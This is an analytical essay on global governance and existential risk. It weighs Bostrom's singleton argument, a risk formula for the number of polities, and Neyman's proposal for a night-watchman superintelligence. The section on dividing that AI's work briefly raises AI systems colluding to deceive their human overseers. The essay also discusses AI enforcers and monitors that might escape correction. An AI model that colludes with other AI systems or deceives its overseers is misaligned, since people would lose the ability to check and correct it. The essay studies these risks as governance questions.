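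Another commenter hoped that settlements could move apart faster than any disaster could follow. A reply pointed out that two probes leaving the same place in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light have a relative speed of about 94% of the speed of light, so a disaster spreading at the speed of light could still catch them. The expansion of the universe would permanently separate distant settlements, but only after billions of years.

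Ord has long thought that all settlements should share a constitution that bans attacks and advanced weapons. He also suggests limiting what most of them can do, for example by having people live simply, or in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside. This would reduce g, but those people would depend on whoever ran the machines, as Cockell's settlers depend on whoever makes the air. Stone's answer is a system of government that reaches every star before or with the settlers, detects everything dangerous, and can't be overthrown. He admits this sounds very authoritarian. A commenter named Buck thought it would be enough to send AI monitors with each ship to enforce a few laws. The settlers would have to trust that whoever wrote those laws had made no serious mistakes, because a correction from Earth could take thousands of years to arrive.

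## Is a world of many independent states too dangerous to keep?

Stone wanted one system of government for every star because he thought billions of independent settlements would almost certainly produce a disaster that destroyed them all. Bostrom has made a similar argument about independent powers in general, including states on Earth. If he is right, the independence that guards against closure is itself dangerous, and people may have to give up some of it to survive.

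### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for more than a world government. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on each other. Any of these could solve problems that require the whole world to cooperate, which independent powers may never solve because nobody above them can hold them to an agreement.

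Arms races are the most familiar danger of a world of many independent states. Two rivals would both be safer and richer if they disarmed, but each fears that the other will cheat. A race to settle space could be just as wasteful, and Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson in which competing settlers use up the resources they are racing for. One state might also use a technological breakthrough to rob or harm everyone else. Bostrom thought a singleton created before the breakthrough could share its benefits more fairly.

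Bostrom also worried about competition that gradually destroys what people value. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that spend time on music, friendship or jokes might earn less than minds that only work, and so afford fewer copies. If one mind in a million only worked, and that group grew 1% a year faster than the rest, it would make up half of all minds after about 1,400 years. In a darker version, people hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs until the economy is very productive but nobody in it is conscious. A country that banned such minds would fall behind countries that allowed them, so he concluded that only a singleton could reliably prevent this outcome, for example by taxing minds that only work and subsidising the others.

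The argument for a world government to manage how minds evolve assumes that countries which grow slowly eventually lose everything. If nobody could conquer them or take their resources, they could stay small and keep their music. A ban on conquest might therefore be enough without such a government.

Bostrom developed the argument about dangerous technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far they have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey, partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed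 every physics department, but students would still have discovered the method, and a few people would have wanted to blow up a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

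Having many states worsens some of these dangers more than others. One of Bostrom's scenarios is a "safe first strike", in which a new technology, such as a way to track every missile submarine, lets whichever side attacks first escape retaliation. Two frightened governments might then start a war that neither wanted. This danger rises quickly with the number of armed states because any two of them could fight, and the nine states that now have nuclear weapons form 36 pairs.

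Easily made weapons are different, since dividing the same eight billion people among more states doesn't create more murderers. But each state has to police its own people, and one that fails endangers all the others. If each of 195 states had a 99.9% chance of policing its people well enough, the chance that all of them did would be only 82%. Bostrom compares a state that refused to watch its citizens closely, even out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that gives pirates a safe haven.

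In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Nick Bostrom argues that extremely effective policing and strong global governance together would protect the world from most "black balls," his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. As an example of such policing, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and computers search the recordings for signs of danger. He doesn't recommend building it, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. But he warns against waiting for a black ball to appear, since treaties can take decades and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass murder tomorrow.

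Such policing would damage the capacity for correction even if every state stayed independent. People who want to remove a government usually need to talk to each other before the police know about it. Bostrom accepts that stronger social control could help despots resist rebellion. He adds that a world government captured by a bad enough ideology might mean "game over for political progress".

Bostrom's earlier paper acknowledged the danger of relying on a singleton. If it went bad, there would be no independent society left to offer refuge, compete with it, intervene or set a better example. He still thought life from Earth would more likely than not end up under one, partly because human groups have grown from bands into chiefdoms, states and alliances. But the number of states has risen greatly since 1945, mainly because empires broke up, so the historical trend is less clear than he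 suggests.

### How many polities would be safest?

Ord's formula for planets also works for states. Suppose that over a century each polity closes with probability p and causes a global catastrophe with probability q, all independently. The risk that every polity closes, added to the risk that at least one causes a catastrophe, is

pⁿ + 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.001, the results are as follows.

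| Polities | Risk that all close | Risk of a catastrophe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 195 | almost 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |

The safest number of independent states here is five. A single state is dangerous because it may lose its capacity for correction, while 195 are nearly as dangerous because so many states could each cause a catastrophe.

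These inputs are invented, and the safest number depends on them. Adding a polity to n others helps as long as pⁿ(1 − p) is greater than about q. If q is one in a hundred, the safest number falls to three, and if q is one in a million, it rises to nine. The safest number also falls to three if a catastrophe counts as ten times as bad as universal closure, because that has almost the same effect as making catastrophes ten times as likely. If q stays at one in a thousand but each polity has an even chance of closing, the safest number is nine. A single polity is safer than two only if each polity is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to close.

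If catastrophes come from wars between pairs of polities, having many polities is more dangerous than the table suggests. If each pair carries a risk of 0.001 and there is no other source of catastrophe, the safest number of polities is four. Ten polities form 45 pairs, which gives a total risk of about 0.044.

A world state might be less likely than rival states to cause a catastrophe, since it would have nobody to race against. But even if it caused none, its total risk would still be 0.2. To match five polities, it would have to be nearly forty times less likely to close than an ordinary polity. The comparison also treats closure as equally bad however long it lasts. If a closed world state usually reopened within a generation, a cautious person might prefer it to any risk of human extinction.

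The formula's most misleading assumption may be that every polity is equally dangerous. Iceland could preserve an open society, but it has no nuclear weapons and isn't about to build any. If only five of the 195 polities could cause a catastrophe, the risk of one would be about 0.005, the same as in a world of five polities. A world of many polities, most of them harmless, would therefore be much safer than one in which all have catastrophic weapons. But harmless polities need protection, and they are only partly independent if one armed power provides it.

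### What a world government would lose

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wanted to end war without having a single state absorb the others. He feared that laws would lose their force as a government's territory grew, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He hoped that peace would come instead from a balance between peoples in "their most vigorous competition", and that trade would give them a reason to keep the peace.

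Kant predicted that a universal despotism would collapse because it was too large. Modern technology makes that less likely, since aircraft, cameras and AI let a government enforce its laws anywhere on Earth. His objection also depends on how the world state comes about. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) connects his warning about despotism with a state of states established by coercion. Kant supported a voluntary federation of republics, which might form around one powerful republic. But a federation that forms voluntarily could still close later.

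In his Cato Institute essay, Somin illustrates this point by supposing that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, that adds up to a risk of about 63%. Somin gives the figure as 37%, which is the chance that democracy survives, so his example supports his argument more strongly than he realised. He expects the true annual risk to be higher where most people are poor and have little experience of democracy, as in much of the world. Even so, he guesses that the chance of a world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two is much less than 50%.

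He also points out that governments have avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly because they fear retaliation. A world government with the only nuclear weapons would have nobody to fear, and a tyrant in charge of it could destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others.

Somin thinks treaties between a few major powers can solve most global problems. Each power knows that the agreement will probably collapse if it cheats, so none can expect to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. His examples include the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced the pollution damaging the ozone layer. That treaty could succeed even if a few small countries ignored it, because a little extra pollution does little harm, but a single laboratory might be enough to defeat a treaty against engineered plagues. Somin's solution therefore works for many of today's problems but not for Bostrom's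 worst cases.

Governments can also agree to compete less with one another, even without a world government. The European Union, Britain and Japan have introduced a minimum tax of 15% on multinational companies, following a plan by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. Somin, who objects to the plan, had doubted that it could succeed without a world government or something like it.

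Robin Hanson used to worry mainly that a world government would decay, destroy civilisation or ban people from settling other planets. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he adds that it might be very good at pursuing bad values. He had proposed "futarchy", a system in which people choose a goal and betting markets predict which policies would achieve it. If a world government used futarchy to pursue a goal it held sacred, and the goal was wrong, efficiency would make the mistake worse. People in today's badly run dictatorships can sometimes evade foolish orders and can see that their neighbours live better, but people under a competent world government could do neither.

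Rivals striking first may not be the only danger before a singleton exists. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post describing funding plans of the Foresight Institute, a research charity, points out that the contest for control inside a dominant AI project would favour ruthless people. A single organisation would also probably put less effort into finding its AI's faults than many independent groups would. The post concedes that many AI powers would bring their own dangers, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons, and that it is hard to say which set of risks is worse.

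Defenders of plural AI can also point out that governments with unchecked power killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, far more than terrorists or criminals did. That record is a strong reason to fear a singleton, and Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2005), called movement towards world government the great political danger. But no private group in the twentieth century could make a weapon that killed a hundred million people. If small groups could do so in future, past killings by governments would be weak evidence of which danger was greater.

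### A common power that only keeps the peace

Some philosophers have looked for an arrangement between world government and complete independence. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for everyone. His meta-utopia of many communities would allow even strict religious or communist ones, as long as everyone was free to leave. A central authority would stop communities from invading each other and settle disputes that they couldn't settle themselves. Nozick admitted that an authority strong enough to do this would be hard to control, but said he had nothing special to add to what others had written about the problem.

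Chandran Kukathas gives central government an even smaller role in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compares a free society to a group of islands, each with its own authority, and bases their legitimacy mainly on people's freedom to leave. He doesn't want a central power to make the islands liberal, because he considers such a power more dangerous than the harm it would prevent. The political theorist Susan Okin objected to arguments of this kind on behalf of women. In her view, a girl with no money or schooling, who has learned that leaving would disgrace her family, can't realistically use her right to leave.

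Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines a similar group of islands with a common government, UniGov, which prevents war, deals with problems such as pollution that cross between islands, and makes sure that children learn about the other islands and can move to them. This partly answers Okin's objection, but it also gives UniGov a say in how every island raises its children. To ensure that people can really leave, an authority might also have to inspect prisons, protect relatives from reprisals, and find another island willing to take the emigrants. Some people stay trapped if it does less than this, but doing all of it requires more than a minimal government.

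The Holy Roman Empire was a rough historical example of a world of many independent states. By the eighteenth century it contained some 300 mostly German territories under an emperor with little power over the larger ones. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) had let their rulers choose between Catholic and Lutheran worship, and had given subjects who disagreed the right to sell their property and leave. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered his Protestant subjects out, and about 20,000 had to leave. Many got only days to prepare, although imperial law entitled them to far longer. Most found refuge in Prussia. They survived as a community more because Prussia wanted them than because the Empire protected their rights. The Empire couldn't prevent conquest either. In 1740 Prussia seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria.

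An AI might be able to do what the Empire was too weak to do. In a 1998 message to a mailing list, Bostrom suggested that a singleton's goal could simply be to let everyone pursue their own goals without coercion. Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more detailed proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The proposal is named after the "night-watchman state", a term Nozick popularised for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. It is meant for a world where the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and people have learned to make AI that reliably does what its designers intend.

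The great powers would jointly write the night watchman's rules and check that its builders had followed them. The watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack would fail and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. It would block or inspect any AI powerful enough to challenge it. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely permit stronger systems, rather than hold back other countries' AI for ever.

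Neyman wants the night watchman to be temporary. Countries could later form a world government if they all chose to, and the major powers could change the night watchman's duties or retire it if they agreed. He would avoid naming the United States and China in its rules, because they might not be important a century from now.

A night watchman that worked as planned would strongly support the survival claim, since no closed state could conquer an open one. Its effect on the restoration claim is less clear, because a ban on invasion also protects dictators from foreign armies. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and within weeks overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed between one and two million people. Neyman's night watchman is itself supposed to prevent genocide, but a government that jailed its critics without massacring them might be safer than it is today. He also wants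 the watchman to keep AI-enforced authoritarianism from becoming permanent, though he doesn't explain how. To do so, it would need to judge when a government had closed, which is far harder than detecting an invasion.

The great powers might also demand exceptions. Neyman suggests, with regret, that China might join only if the rules allowed it to invade Taiwan. That exception would give up one of the open societies the agreement was supposed to protect. A commenter doubted that any major country would give up invasion as a last resort, or accept a ban on "underhanded" bargaining, since most negotiators use whatever leverage they have.

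### Who would restrain the enforcer?

Another commenter asked who would oversee the night watchman. Any power able to keep every border open can also close them all. If it did, no one outside its control would be left to shelter refugees or help reopen the borders.

The trade-off formula shows roughly how reliable such an enforcer must be. Suppose it cuts each polity's chance of causing a catastrophe by 90%, but has a probability c of closing and taking every polity with it. With the earlier numbers, a world of ten polities and no enforcer has a risk of about 1%. An enforcer makes that world safer only if c is below about 0.9% per century, or one chance in 11,000 per year. No human government's record could justify such confidence. If each polity instead had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 18%, and an enforcer would be worth having if c were below about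 16%. The case for a common power therefore depends mainly on how dangerous independent states become. If AI makes weapons of mass destruction easy to build, even a fairly untrustworthy enforcer might be better than none.

An enforcer that lasts only a short time has less time to become a dictatorship. At Somin's annual risk of 1%, the chance of that happening would be 10% within ten years, compared with 63% within a century. But Neyman's plan for retiring the night watchman requires the major powers to agree, so any power that benefits from it could keep it in place by refusing. If five such powers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all five agreeing would be only 33%. It would be safer for the enforcer's authority to expire automatically unless all five renewed it, though nobody could force the enforcer to obey the deadline.

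Several enforcers could restrain each other. Suppose three powers keep the peace and any intervention needs the approval of two. If each has an independent 10% chance of losing its capacity for correction, the chance that two or more lose it is 2.8%. One power also can't block a rescue by itself. But if all three depend on the same AI supplier, they could fail together, and the risk could be as high as 10%, the same as with a single enforcer.

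Such powers can also cooperate to keep other societies closed. After Napoleon's defeat, Europe's great powers met regularly to preserve the peace. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to act against revolutions in other states. Austrian troops ended constitutional government in Naples the following year, and in 1823 a French army restored the Spanish king's absolute power. Britain objected to these interventions but didn't stop them. Peace between the great powers had made it easier for them to suppress reform in weaker countries.

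Enforcers that distrust each other are less likely to collude, but they may be unable to act. At the United Nations, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the use of force. The Council could authorise the defence of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman considers a version in which a Chinese night watchman oversees the United States and its allies, and an American one oversees everyone else. He sees that they might disagree over Taiwan but doesn't say who would decide. A commenter preferred to give each night watchman its own territory and let people move between them. People could then leave a bad enforcer, but conquest would be possible again if one enforcer became much stronger than the other.

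Neyman also suggests dividing the work within a single system. One AI would decide what keeping the peace requires, another would check that the decision was within the rules, and a third would carry it out. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a similar principle in computer security. seL4, a small program at the core of some secure operating systems, gives each component only the powers it needs, so a hacker who takes over one doesn't control the rest. In a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency, it helped protect autonomous vehicles against professional hackers. But the components of an ordinary program don't have goals and can't conspire, whereas AIs trained in the same way might make the same mistake or help each other deceive the people overseeing them. The AI that carries out decisions would also control all the weapons, unless several countries kept enough of their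 own to resist it.

AI inspectors that forget what they see could make surveillance less dangerous. Another commenter on Neyman's post proposed using AIs to search laboratories for weapons of mass destruction, then erasing everything they had learned except their report on the weapons. A human inspector can't forget a scandal or a list of dissidents seen by chance. Someone warned in reply that people would be right not to trust a promise to search only for weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use the system for other purposes once it existed.

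AI might also let independent states make binding agreements without a central power, which would weaken Bostrom's main argument for a singleton. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's code. If each program can verify that the other will cooperate, both can cooperate even where neither could otherwise rely on the other. Governments would find this harder because engineers still can't reliably predict a large AI model's behavior by examining it, and a government could show inspectors one program while secretly running another.

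### Sharing out space before anyone can take it

Even a reliable ban on conquest wouldn't stop one country from taking most of the Sun's energy, since nobody owns it yet. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* therefore proposes that the night watchman block early claims to space. Neyman imagines that England signed a treaty in 1700 that gave up Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks people today should reject it, because the powers that signed it had no right to speak for later generations and didn't know how much they were giving away. He would open parts of space to claims gradually but hasn't worked out how.

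A commenter considered this unnecessary, because later powers ignore claims that nobody can enforce. In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the newly found lands between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and England, France and the Dutch ignored it. But those countries had their own ships. If the first country to reach most of the asteroids could also keep others away, it could enforce its claim without a treaty.

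Countries are most likely to agree on a division while none knows who will be ahead. If two countries each have a 50% chance of taking everything, both may prefer a guaranteed half. Once one has a 90% chance, it will probably demand about 90%. Another commenter pointed out that banning war makes an early agreement more important. Countries now bargain knowing they can go to war as a last resort if talks fail. If nobody could fight, each would bargain based on what it would get without a deal, and nobody has settled how much unclaimed sunlight that would include. A power that expected to lose under the new rules might refuse to let anyone build the night watchman.

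Past agreements of this kind have held up best where there was little to gain by breaking them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze all territorial claims and still holds, but nobody has found a way to mine the continent at a profit. The deep seabed has valuable metals, which are the common heritage of mankind under a UN convention. The United States never joined that convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for American companies to mine there without the approval of the international authority in charge. Asteroids and sunlight could eventually be worth far more than anything on the seabed. Sharing them would probably require several countries to have their own rockets and factories in space, so that none could gain by breaking the agreement.
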